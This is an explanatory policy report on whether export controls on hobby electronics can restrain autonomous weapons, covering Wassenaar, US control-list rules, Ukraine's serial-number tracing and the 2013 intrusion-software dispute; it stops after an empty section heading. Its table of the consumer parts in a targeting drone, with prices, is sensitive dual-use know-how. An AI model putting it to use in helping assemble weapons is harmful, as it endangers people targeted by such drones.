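# Can export controls on components limit autonomous weapons built from consumer parts?

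## How export controls work and what a targeting drone is made of

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. They cover finished weapons and also dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools, lasers and navigation sensors. A component-level control is an export rule on a part, software or know-how rather than on a finished weapon.

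An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person confirming the choice. Until recently, the equipment for this came from arms manufacturers, whose exports already required government licenses. A small, cheap drone can now do much of the same work with electronics made for hobbyists, film crews and robotics students. Whether export controls could usefully cover those electronics depends on what the law can describe and what such a drone contains.

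### Wassenaar and national law

Much of the dual-use export law in Europe, North America and Japan originates in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states. Its predecessor, CoCom (the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls), was a group of 17 states that restricted sales to the Eastern Bloc during the Cold War. By the Arrangement's own account, CoCom's members decided that an East-West focus was no longer appropriate, ended the committee on 31 March 1994 and agreed on a replacement in December 1995. Thirty-three states, including Russia and Ukraine, founded the Arrangement in July 1996, and India became its 42nd member in 2017.

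The replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is much looser. Its members agree by consensus on two control lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use items, which set out the items that need an export licence and describe each by technical parameters. But the arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), which collect its founding texts, make the decision to allow or refuse any export the "sole responsibility" of each state. One member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. For the more sensitive items, a member that approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years must tell the rest within 60 days.

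Consensus also means that a single state can block a new entry, and the European Commission (2025) attributes recent difficulty in reaching agreement to Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine. Members' decisions have no legal force until each state writes them into national law, which takes time. The EU incorporated the Wassenaar list of December 2024 in November 2025 (*Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2025) and the decisions of 2025 in September 2026 (*EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Britain implements the changes by amending its own regulations and informs exporters through notices such as *NTE 2025/13* (UK government, 2025).

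China is not a member, although Chinese factories make a large share of the world's hobby drones and the electronics inside them. Parts stocked by any electronics shop also do badly on most of the members' criteria for listing an item. An item should be a major or key element in developing, producing or using military equipment. States should then consider whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether buyers can get an equivalent from a country that does not control it. For the Sensitive List, a shorter list of items under closer watch, the criteria add that "General commercially applied materials or components should not be included."

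### Inside a list entry

The Wassenaar dual-use list has nine categories, running from special materials to aerospace. The American version, the Commerce Control List, adds a tenth for nuclear items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports, divides each category into five groups, listed in its *Part 772*: equipment and components (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Cameras, for instance, fall under 6A003, where 6 stands for sensors and lasers and A for equipment.

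An entry names an item and usually a threshold, the parameter value above which the control applies. For example, entry 1.A.3 in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers film, sheet, tape or ribbon of certain heat-resistant plastics if it is thicker than 0.254 millimetres or has a coating of carbon, graphite, metal or magnetic material. A note exempts copper-coated film for printed circuit boards, because controlling it would bring much of the electronics industry under licensing. Uncoated film 0.25 millimetres thick is outside the entry and film 0.26 millimetres thick is inside it, which a customs officer can check with a gauge.

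Members revisit the thresholds every year. In December 2025, they updated the entries for cameras and imaging sensors, among others, and deleted some for underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). The new list came out on 5 December (University of Liège, *Chaudfontaine Newsletter*, 2025).

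Controls on software and know-how mostly depend on the hardware entries. "Technology" here means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, from blueprints to hands-on training. It is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item, which is a narrow test. BIS illustrates it with an imaginary product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A factory using production techniques A, B and C can reach 399 MHz at best, but adding D and E lets it reach 400. Only D and E are "required", because they take the product to the threshold, so A, B and C need no licence even if the factory cannot do without them.

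This test excludes most machine learning. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would usually fail the "required" test, even when the finished model that uses them is controlled. Training data can come closer to meeting the test, because when people select and label images for a particular purpose, that purpose is visible in the data set. Many arms producers commission their own data, which Brockmann thinks helps enforcement by making the link to a weapon easier to establish.

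For physical parts, the decisive phrase is "specially designed". Many entries cover a listed item together with components specially designed for it. American law defines the phrase in two steps, which BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) call catch and release. The catch covers any part whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance in the entry, and any part for use in or with a listed item. The release then excludes many of these parts. Screws and springs are excluded whatever product they are used in. So is a part that has the same function and performance, and essentially the same shape, as one already used in an unlisted product that is in production. A part developed for general purposes, with no particular product in mind, is also excluded if documents from the time show this.

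BIS uses a garage-door opener to illustrate the catch, the part of its rule that brings items under control. One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. An opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so someone could conceivably misuse it, but its development gave it none of the special properties the entry covers, and it is not caught. To illustrate the release, which exempts some items that would otherwise be caught, the agency uses a fuel pump from a lightly controlled civil aircraft. The pump is released if the maker reshapes it only to fit a military aircraft, but not if the maker also changes its performance.

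BIS advises that a component first developed for a tightly controlled system is no longer "specially designed" once the same component is used in an ordinary consumer product that is in production. This largely determines the legal status of hobby electronics, which does not change even if an army buys the parts by the thousand. Other countries use the same phrase, but Brockmann notes that they interpret it more strictly or more leniently.

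Published software and information generally fall outside export controls under the public-domain exemption. The General Software Note at the front of the Wassenaar list exempts programs "in the public domain", and also programs on unrestricted retail sale that a buyer can install without much help. A parallel note on technology exempts public information and basic scientific research. Under the American rule, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software is no longer subject to the export regulations once it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. The exemption protects open research. It also reflects a practical limit, since licensing officers cannot hold back a file that anyone abroad can already download.

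The exemption for published software and information has exceptions. Some published encryption software is still controlled, and since 2020 so are files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. Governments can therefore withdraw the exemption from a particular kind of file, though a program that recognises objects in pictures has thousands of uses, unlike a gun file. The exemption doesn't cover hardware such as circuit boards, however widely they are sold. A board escapes control only if it stays under the thresholds or passes the "specially designed" test.

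### Buyers, uses and licences

No list can name everything a weapon maker might want to buy, so states also use end-use controls, often called catch-alls. These require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will use it or what they will use it for. The strongest cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. In 2003, Wassenaar's members agreed on a narrower control for conventional weapons. It applies only to destinations under an arms embargo, and only when the authorities have told the exporter that the item is or may be for a military end-use. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. The suggested definition of military end-use is use in conjunction with an item on the national munitions list, but each state writes its own definition.

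A seller who suspects nothing and hears nothing from the government has no duty under the 2003 text. The members tried to narrow that gap with a list of mostly common-sense questions for exporters. These ask whether the exporter can find out who the customer is, whether the customer has ties to the military and seems to understand the product, and whether the shipping route is odd or the offered price suspiciously good.

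Governments also restrict sales to particular buyers. The BIS Entity List names foreign parties to whom sellers may not ship specified goods without a licence. The agency added 29 entries on 9 October 2025, by the University of Liège's count, with 19 in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 29 were addresses with no company attached, presumably because the firms there change often.

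When a sale does need a licence, officials try to judge the risk of diversion, which happens when a lawfully sold item reaches a user the control is meant to exclude. Under guidance that Wassenaar's members adopted in 2007, they first consider whether the sale is plausible. They compare the data sheet and the quantity with the stated use, look at what they already know about each party, and take account of refusals that other members have reported. In harder cases they may consult the intelligence services, visit the buyer, or seek a formal assurance from the buyer's government about the final use. Plenty of trade in listed goods is not reviewed this way, because governments also issue general licences that cover a class of goods for a group of countries.

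### The parts of a targeting drone

A small drone that uses software to help find or strike a target has an airframe, motors, a battery and an explosive charge. Five other parts handle sensing, decision-making and steering, and civilians can buy all five. The retail prices below are approximate and in US dollars.

| Part | What it does | Who supplies it to civilians | Rough price, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
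| Camera | Supplies the picture | Raspberry Pi and many Chinese module makers, often using Sony sensors | $15–50; heat-sensing models cost hundreds |
| Small AI computer | Runs image-recognition models on the drone itself | Nvidia, with its Jetson boards; Raspberry Pi, with an add-on chip | $100–500 |
| Recognition software | Finds and labels objects in the picture | Universities, companies and volunteers who publish it online | Free |
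| Autopilot | Keeps the drone stable and steers it along a route | Hobby-electronics firms for the board; open-source projects such as ArduPilot and PX4 for the software | $30–300 for the board |
| Radio link | Carries commands to the drone and video back | Hobby-radio makers, mostly Chinese | $50–300 |

All five parts have large civilian markets. Farmers use them to survey crops, ecologists to count animals, and students to build robots. The small AI computer is the newest of the five, and its price has fallen the most sharply. In December 2024, Nvidia halved the price of its entry-level Jetson kit from $499 to $249. Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia boards in downed Russian drones. No single category on a control list covers all five parts. The camera falls under sensors, the computer under computers, the radio under telecommunications and the autopilot under navigation, so a government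 that wanted to control the whole kit would have to write or amend entries in each of those categories.

The parts can support very different degrees of human control. In remote piloting, a person watches the video and flies the drone all the way to the target. In last-stretch guidance, a person chooses the target and software steers the drone onto it, so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the radio link in the final seconds. In autonomous targeting, software both selects and attacks the target without a person confirming the choice.

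Remote piloting, last-stretch guidance and autonomous targeting are far apart morally and legally, but they use nearly the same hardware. Remote piloting can do without the small AI computer. The other two can run on the same camera, computer and autopilot, and they differ in their software and in whether that software waits for a person. A filming drone that keeps a cyclist in the frame already follows an object its owner has picked out on a screen. A threshold written in pixels or operations per second cannot separate these uses, because the numbers are the same for all of them. Exporters get little help from other parts of the law. Brockmann points out that states have still not codified which military uses of AI deserve especially strict export control, even after many years of discussion about autonomous weapons.

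### One camera board and the rules

Suppose that a small American firm designs a $25 camera board for robotics students and receives an order from abroad. Its export clerk starts with the munitions list, as the American order of review requires, and finds nothing like the board. The clerk then compares the board's data sheet with the camera thresholds in the current edition of Category 6 of the Commerce Control List. Those thresholds may change as Washington adopts what Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2025. The camera entries mainly cover equipment such as image intensifiers, very fast scientific cameras and heat-sensing arrays, and an ordinary colour sensor like those in phones falls well short of the thresholds. If the board had a heat sensor, the clerk might have to stop here and apply for a licence.

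The clerk next checks whether the board is "specially designed", because some entries cover components for listed military systems and a camera could plausibly be part of a military drone. The release applies because the firm developed the board for general use, as its design notes and marketing plan from the time show. It would still apply if an arms company later bought the identical board, but the clerk would have to start again for a new version developed to that company's specification. The board's driver program and manual are free on the firm's public website, so they count as published and need no licence.

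The board is therefore classified as EAR99, the American label for goods that the export regulations cover but the control list does not name. Most EAR99 goods can go to most countries without a licence, and many sellers in practice stop checking there, but the clerk still needs to look at the destination and the buyer. Sanctions on some destinations, such as Russia since 2022, are so broad that even ordinary consumer electronics need a licence. The buyer's name or address may also be on the Entity List. If neither applies, the clerk turns to questions like those that Wassenaar's members drew up. An order of twenty boards for a school in Brazil raises no concerns under these questions. An order of five thousand boards for an untraceable trading company that shows no understanding of what the board does and offers well over the list price raises several, and the firm ought to call BIS before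 it ships anything.

If BIS then requires a licence application, officials will ask why a trading company needs five thousand cameras. They may refuse the licence, or grant it on condition that the buyer confirms delivery. After that, they have little control over the goods. Wassenaar's 2007 guidance says that inspections at the buyer's premises require the buyer's consent, that nobody can enforce them, and that their only benefit is information for future licence decisions.

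## Three answers to whether controls on parts can work

Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement could propose a list entry for autopilots, small AI computers or other parts of a targeting drone. Researchers and officials give roughly three answers about what such an entry would achieve. Sceptics think controls on parts cannot hold, because the parts are general-purpose and buyers can find them anywhere. Defenders of the controls concede that many parts will get through but value the extra cost and delay. Advocates of end-use control would leave most parts off the lists and regulate the buyer, the purpose and the finished weapon.

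Few of these people wrote about hobby drones. Some wrote about large AI models, others about face recognition or the sanctions on Russia, so applying their arguments to a $100 autopilot sometimes goes further than they did.

### Controls on parts cannot hold

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make the technical case in *Mind the Gap*, a paper on the military use of large AI models. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker at the messaging service Signal. They argue that AI systems contain no "unique or distinct" hardware or software that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. Researchers developed the neural networks behind today's models between the 1960s and the 1980s, and the recent gains came from graphics processors, which existing rules already partly cover.

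The argument applies fairly easily to drones. A small AI computer does the same arithmetic whether the picture shows a cow or a tank, so a government that restricts these computers to keep them out of weapons also restricts them for farmers.

Khlaaf and colleagues also reject a threshold on computing power. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. They point out that almost no model passed that threshold in 2024, and that developers had matched large models with far less computing. A narrow model built for one military task can also do that task better than a large general one. Recognition software for a drone is narrow in this way and has to be small enough to run on a cheap board, so a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary computers would probably not cover it.

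This paper gives sceptics only limited support, because it does favour controls. It argues that the data an AI system learns from sets it apart. It is open to export restrictions on data for military surveillance and target acquisition, and says developers should keep personal data out of commercial models. Brockmann similarly argues that training data can reveal a military purpose.

The lack of a distinctive AI part shows that controls would put some burden on civilians, but not that they would be futile. Export law has never required a listed item to be unique to weapons, and thresholds can exempt ordinary civilian versions. To argue that controls would be futile, sceptics also need to show that weapon builders could still get the parts.

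The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made that claim in January 2026, when the preamble to its interim rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), cited "broad foreign availability" as a reason to let commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance go to most Wassenaar members without a licence. The agency added that consumers could now buy capabilities that once gave a military advantage, at much lower prices, and that export controls had not kept pace. In August, a final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) went further, lifting national-security controls on drones that fly for less than three hours and on certain specially designed parts that the agency judged to provide no significant military or intelligence capability. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* attributes the change to the same reasoning, that many of the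 traditional thresholds no longer did much for security because commercial drones were on sale worldwide.

The foreign-availability argument is that when one country refuses to sell a part, the buyer orders an equivalent from another and loses a little time. The refusing country loses the sale and whatever it might have learned from the order, and the money goes to a foreign competitor, who can use it to improve the rival product. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the converse point that export controls work best where the United States has a technological advantage that no other country can match (CNAS 2020). No Western country has that kind of advantage in hobby autopilots or radio links.

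Sceptics add that controls can do harm. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the Trump administration concluded that the old drone rules were undermining American competitiveness without meaningfully advancing national security. A commentator in the Lowy Institute's *Dual use conundrum* blames American chip controls for a large underground market in Nvidia processors and for China's retaliatory restrictions on exports of two metals that chipmakers need.

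BIS was hardly a neutral judge of its own rules. It was looking for controls to relax because a June 2025 executive order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", had told the Commerce Department to speed up drone exports to foreign partners. BIS expected the January change to spare exporters only about 30 licence applications a year, although that figure leaves out sales that firms never attempted because they needed a licence.

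If the sceptics are right, a buyer who loses one supplier should find another within weeks, at close to the retail price, and go on making as many weapons as before. Any definition of the controlled part should either restrict robotics classes or fail to cover drone makers. A lasting gap between what excluded buyers and other buyers pay would count against this view, as would a control list entry that covered the parts weapon makers want and left nearly all civilian trade alone.

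### Controls that leak still help

Ukraine's government bases its argument on the foreign parts its investigators recover from Russian missiles and drones. They note the serial numbers and send them to the countries whose companies made the parts. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the president's commissioner for sanctions policy, explained the method to journalists on 3 July 2026, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026). Knowing the type of chip helps an investigator little, since its maker may have sold millions. A serial number identifies one unit, and the maker's records may show which distributor bought it and when. Officials can then question the distributor and trace later sales. Vlasiuk summed up his request to partner governments as "there are serial numbers, investigate and stop this".

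He concedes that, despite the restrictions, parts made in 2025 were still reaching Russia when he spoke and some manufacturers had not stopped exporting. But he credits joint work with manufacturers and foreign police for the fact that one Dutch company's components disappeared from Russia's Shahed attack drones. He also defends the bans on selling Russia machine tools, chemicals and other critical materials. He maintains that Russia cannot make the electronic parts itself and that these bans are meant to keep it from acquiring the means to do so.

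Benjamin Hilgenstock, an economist at the Kyiv School of Economics who studies the sanctions, made a more modest version of the argument in the German broadcaster DW's *Western parts in Russian drones* (2025). He said nobody can be expected to stop every computer chip, but Russia pays far more for these parts than any other country. He counts it as a success that Russia therefore gets fewer and possibly worse parts for its money, and that everything takes longer.

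How far controls reduce the number of drones a buyer can get depends on prices. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and controlled parts make up a share *s* of the cost. If controls multiply the price of those parts by *m*, the drone costs 1 + *s*(*m* − 1) times as much as before, and a fixed budget buys 1/(1 + *s*(*m* − 1)) as many. With *s* at 0.3 and *m* at 2, each drone costs $1,300 and the buyer gets 23 per cent fewer. But if a firm outside the controls sells an adequate substitute at one and a half times the old price, buyers will choose it and get only 13 per cent fewer. A government that can raise its drone budget by 30 per cent can buy as many drones as before even if the controlled parts double in price.

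Defenders say controls can help investigators as well as raise prices. An excluded buyer has to work through intermediaries, and every extra sale creates invoices, bank transfers and shipping records that an investigator may later find. Hilgenstock admits that this is "a bit of a cat-and-mouse game", because a trader under sanctions can set up a new company three doors down. Many Western-brand parts also come from factories in Southeast Asia and never enter the EU, so European customs officers cannot inspect them. He would therefore make manufacturers do more to check their distributors, much as banks check customers for money laundering. Banks needed decades and heavy investment to develop those checks, and he reports that several EU governments, including Germany's, are not convinced that companies should have to do more.

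Some analysts defend export controls as a way to delay adversaries. The CNAS commentary from 2020 describes keeping America's military adversaries several years behind as "incredibly important". Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, is more guarded about AI models. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls can delay the spread of a technology but may not contain it permanently. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to build better jammers and interceptors before the other side's drones improve.

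If this view is right, parts should still arrive, but later, at higher prices and through more intermediaries, and weapon makers should settle for older or worse substitutes. After investigators trace a batch of parts, that manufacturer's parts should turn up less often in the wreckage. It would count against this view if buyers barred by the controls paid close to retail prices, or if weapons contained parts as new as those in shops and their designs stayed the same each time the rules were tightened.

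Rising output would not refute Hilgenstock, since output might have risen faster without controls. His position is therefore hard to test without comparing, for example, drone production or design before and after a particular measure. President Zelenskyy made a stronger claim in October 2025, when he said the threat would become "drastically smaller" if certain countries shut down the schemes that supply Russia. Higher prices alone would not support that claim.

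### Control the use, the buyer and the finished weapon

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI wrote in November 2025 about civilian technologies that armies and police forces build into their equipment, with face recognition as their main example. They think export controls can reduce some of the risk, though they share some of the sceptics' premises. States hesitate to list anything with a large civilian market, and Wassenaar's members struggle to agree on new entries. Software is also hard to control because a seller can transfer it electronically or let a customer use it online, and governments differ on which of those acts needs a licence.

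Bromley and Maletta's main proposal is to widen the catch-all beyond the narrow terms of Wassenaar's 2003 text. They suggest that states consider covering unlisted items that someone might incorporate into military or security equipment. Such a rule could require a licence to export an ordinary drone autopilot to a weapons workshop, but not to a maker of crop-spraying equipment.

Bromley and Maletta do not rule out new list entries if states choose technical parameters that keep the controls feasible and proportionate. They also want governments to explain the rules to companies and universities that have never dealt with them, and to attach compliance conditions to research funding for dual-use projects. Where the law does not require it, firms should still examine what their customers may do with a product, as international guidelines on business and human rights already recommend. But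 they expect the limits of export controls to become more apparent as civilian and military production merge.

American policy on small drones now reflects the sceptics' premise and includes something like this remedy. In its August rule, BIS kept its controls on military end uses and end users for the short-endurance drones that it released from national-security controls.

A separate literature on arms control reaches a similar conclusion from the history of weapons bans. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, both then at CNAS, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and argues that a ban on all military AI would be about as workable as a ban on industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. States of that era did agree to ban particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth judge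 any proposed limit by whether it is desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on whether states find the weapon more horrible than useful. Feasibility requires a clear line, the ability to comply, some way to see whether others comply, and preferably a small number of countries whose agreement is essential.

Compliance with limits on autonomous drones would be hard to verify, because an armed drone looks the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets, and a state could change the software after an inspection. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could ban all weaponised small drones, however simple their software. Observers could check compliance with that rule by looking at the weapon. But armies would also have to give up remotely piloted drones, which would be hard for those that rely on them to accept. Scharre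 and Lamberth find that states rarely surrender a weapon that gives them a critical advantage.

Narrow listing fits into this approach where a few firms supply something everyone needs. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) think controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce. Their study for the UN's disarmament research institute, *Modernizing Arms Control*, proposes controls on specific applications instead, or on the chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud computing behind them. Chipmaking equipment was the clearest candidate at the time. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 paper from a Georgetown University research centre, favoured controlling it over controlling chips, and warned that controls on chips alone would prompt the targeted countries to build their own factories. Scharre and Lamberth repeat the warning for export controls in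 general. A drone's camera, autopilot and radio have no comparable bottleneck, but its small AI computer may have one, since it depends on fairly advanced chips.

Sytsma's long-run advice for AI models is similarly to control what turns a model into a harm. For a drone, that might be the explosive charge, which most states already regulate far more tightly than any circuit board.

The historical record partly supports this group's view and partly counts against it. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Limits on submarine warfare and on the bombing of cities collapsed once they became inconvenient in wartime. End-use controls differ because a licensing officer applies them before the sale, but the finding weakens any plan that relies on soldiers to keep to permitted uses afterwards.

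Controls on finished weapons have also disappointed. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement that restricts exports of missiles and drones able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan, calls such mechanisms "feckless" and names the United States as the worst offender against the regime. It notes that some experts want to limit the spread of drone technology instead of the aircraft, the opposite of the lesson Bromley and Maletta drew. But the regime was designed for large, expensive machines, so its failures are weaker evidence about controls on quadcopters.

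If the advocates of end-use control are right, rules on buyers and purposes should stop about as much diversion as a broad parts list would, with less damage to civilian trade, and a few well-chosen entries on a control list should be hard to work around. Evidence against them would include weapons full of parts from retail orders that gave a careful seller no reason for suspicion. It would also weaken their case if governments adopted wider catch-all controls and then seldom used them.

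### The points in dispute

Sceptics and those who would control at least some parts disagree about how much civilian trade an acceptable definition would catch. Nobody expects a perfect definition of a military autopilot or a targeting computer. Persi Paoli and colleagues recall the complaint that Wassenaar's 2013 entry on intrusion software was broad enough to cover the tools that testers use to find security holes. Security researchers protested in 2015 when the United States proposed to adopt the entry.

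Sceptics tend to think of enforcement at customs, where an officer can't tell which of two identical boards will end up in a weapon. Vlasiuk and Hilgenstock focus on manufacturers' sales records, which may reveal a diversion months after it happened if companies keep them well and governments require companies to check them.

Every position depends on an assumption about substitutes, because the price and quality of the next-best part limit how much a control can hinder a determined buyer. That limit may be high for some drone parts and close to zero for others, and it can fall when a control leads someone to start making the part domestically.

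An extra $300 per drone adds $30 million to an order of 100,000 but only $3,000 to an order of ten. Vlasiuk and Hilgenstock write about a state at war, and their argument gives little reason to think controls would hinder a small armed group that needs only a few weapons.

Finally, the three camps disagree about whether officials can control how parts are used more effectively than they can control the parts themselves. An end-use rule depends on knowing who the buyer is, and a front company can lie about that. A listed part needs a licence no matter who orders it, so a front company would have to lie to a government, but the licensing officer would still have to detect the lie.

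## Can a rule define the item? Intrusion software

Before officials can license a part or a program, they need a description that tells exporters whether the rule covers their product. Sceptics doubt that anyone can write one for general-purpose technology. Wassenaar's members tried to write one for software in December 2013, when they added entries for tools connected with "intrusion software", roughly, code that gets into a phone or computer and spies on its owner. The entries took more than eight years to reach American law. American officials published a draft, received hundreds of objections and later explained in writing why they had dropped it, so the dispute is the best-documented test of whether a control list can describe a program by what it does.

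### Spyware sales and the 2013 proposals

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the opened archives of fallen governments showed journalists and campaigners which companies had supplied the security services. Maurer's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), testimony to the Helsinki Commission, a US body that monitors human rights, describes sales by North American and European firms to agencies in countries including Bahrain and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Human rights groups sued a French company for supplying the Libyan government with equipment that activists said had enabled the torture of dissidents. In Britain, Privacy International and other groups pressed ministers to restrict software that let governments read email and instant messages and watch people through their webcams, according to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018).

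One product the drafters had in mind was FinFisher. Just Security, an online law journal, reported that FinFisher's parent company marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware on a target's computer without the owner's knowledge. Existing export rules did not cover some products of this kind. The French and British governments, which had drawn particular criticism for allowing such sales, each submitted a proposal to Wassenaar, and all 41 members at the time agreed to both in December 2013. Maurer regards this as a precedent because it brought human rights into an arrangement whose stated purpose was to prevent destabilising build-ups of weapons.

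The members created two sets of controls. One covers systems that monitor internet traffic across a national network. The other, which caused nearly all the later trouble, covers tools for intrusion software.

### What the entries covered

A program must meet two conditions to fit the definition of intrusion software. First, its makers must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", the techniques that stop a device from running unsafe code. Second, it must either take or alter data on the device, or change another program's "standard execution path", the order in which that program carries out its steps, making that program run instructions supplied from outside.

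Notes to the definition exclude debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine. They also exclude software that protects copyrighted material and software that owners install to track or recover their equipment. The drafters evidently saw that the definition could otherwise cover these products.

Intrusion software itself never went on the list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012–2016*, a set of briefing slides, gives two reasons. Every instance of intrusion software is different, and if the list named it, any infected device could become an export violation. A traveller might then have needed a licence to take an infected laptop across a border.

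The members controlled items and know-how related to intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. Entry 4.A.5 covered systems and equipment, and 4.D.4 covered software, for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. Entry 4.E.1.c covered the technology, or know-how, for developing intrusion software.

These entries put the term "intrusion software" in quotation marks and define it in a separate part of the list. Access Now, a digital rights group, blamed this separation for some of the public confusion. Many readers thought the list banned the software itself, or banned its export, when it only required a licence for certain things connected with it.

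### Three cases under the 2013 text

Suppose a company sells a police force a system for reading suspects' messages. One program hides on the suspect's phone and sends back data. Because it avoids detection and extracts information, it is intrusion software, which the list does not control. An officer uses a console to choose a phone, send commands and read what comes back. The company specially designed the console's software to operate and communicate with the hidden program, so 4.D.4 covers that software and the company needs a licence to export it. The drafters wanted to cover this case, and the rule works well here because the company cannot plausibly present the console as anything else.

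A penetration tester breaks into a client's network with the client's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Commercial tools for this work automate the break-in. The code they place on the client's machines may defeat the machines' protections and run instructions from outside, which makes it intrusion software. Because the tool exists largely to generate and deliver that code, 4.D.4 on an ordinary reading covers it as well as the police console. The client's consent makes no difference, because the definition describes what the code does to the device and doesn't mention whether the owner agreed. The public-domain exemption would cover a free tool on a public website, but it might not cover a company's proprietary version.

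In the third case, a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a router made by a German company and emails the company an explanation, with a short program that proves the flaw is real. The program may be intrusion software, which the researcher could send freely. But the explanation of how to write such a program could count as technology for its development under 4.E.1.c, and would need a licence. If the researcher had posted the same explanation on an open website, where criminals as well as the manufacturer could read it, the public-domain exemption would have applied. The 2013 text therefore put a heavier burden on private reporting, which gives a manufacturer time to fix its product, than on publication.

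### The American draft of 2015

American agencies usually need about six months to adopt Wassenaar's annual changes. This time they took almost three times as long, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a proposed rule for public comment instead of a final rule. Maurer calls this unusual and welcomes it.

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, a draft rule published in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015, proposed requiring a licence to export the listed items anywhere except Canada. BIS gave penetration-testing products as an example of what the new entries covered, and said the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". Officials would look favourably on applications to sell to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, to certain commercial partners in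 friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They would review other applications case by case, but would normally refuse any item that had or supported "rootkit" or "zero-day" capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a device, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

The draft also removed exemptions that security companies relied on. Many penetration-testing products already fell under the encryption controls, and a licence exception let firms export them without applying for each sale. BIS proposed to end that exception for the newly listed items and to withdraw an exemption for mass-market software. It expected to issue broad licences to make up for the loss. Applicants would have to describe how each product worked and, if BIS asked, hand over parts of its source code.

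BIS asked companies how many more licences they would need and whether the rule would harm legitimate research. The Federal Register's page for the draft lists 264 comments, though BIS later put the number at almost 300. According to BIS, the main complaints were that the entries covered more than their drafters had intended and did not accurately describe the intended items, that the licensing burden fell on sales that improved security, and that the control on know-how could cripple research.

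Google, Cisco and Symantec objected, and Synack, FireEye and other security firms formed a coalition against the draft. Google was especially concerned about the effect on companies that pay outsiders to find flaws in their products. These companies receive reports from researchers in dozens of countries and discuss them with their engineers, some of whom are foreign nationals. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so discussing a report in a California office might require a licence.

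The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that the only difference between an academic demonstration of a flaw and a zero-day for sale is the price tag. The draft rule exempted published work but controlled proprietary work, and researchers often keep a finding private at first so that the maker can fix the flaw before others learn of it. Commerce Department officials responded that they did not want to limit security research, or even the legal trade in zero-days. Researchers were unwilling to rely on officials' intentions, because prosecutors had stretched the wording of an American computer-crime law in several cases.

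Other objections concerned the definition itself. Symantec and FireEye pointed out that ordinary protective software also hooks into other programs and modifies their code. In their *Wassenaar public comment*, a group of security researchers called the definition "extremely broad" because it centres on changing a program's execution path, which harmless software also does. Any tool that made such software safer or more reliable would then be controlled.

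Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) argue in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the definition is both too broad and too narrow. They say it covers much of the security industry, noting that a firewall extracts data from a network and an antivirus product extracts it from a computer. This overstates the definition's reach, since a program must also avoid detection or defeat a protection, and an ordinary firewall does neither. Their second criticism is harder to answer. Many break-in techniques exploit a simple error in a program's logic without making it run outside instructions, so if the members meant to cover break-in techniques generally, the definition leaves out many of them.

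BIS withdrew the draft in July 2015.

### Whether the text or the draft was at fault

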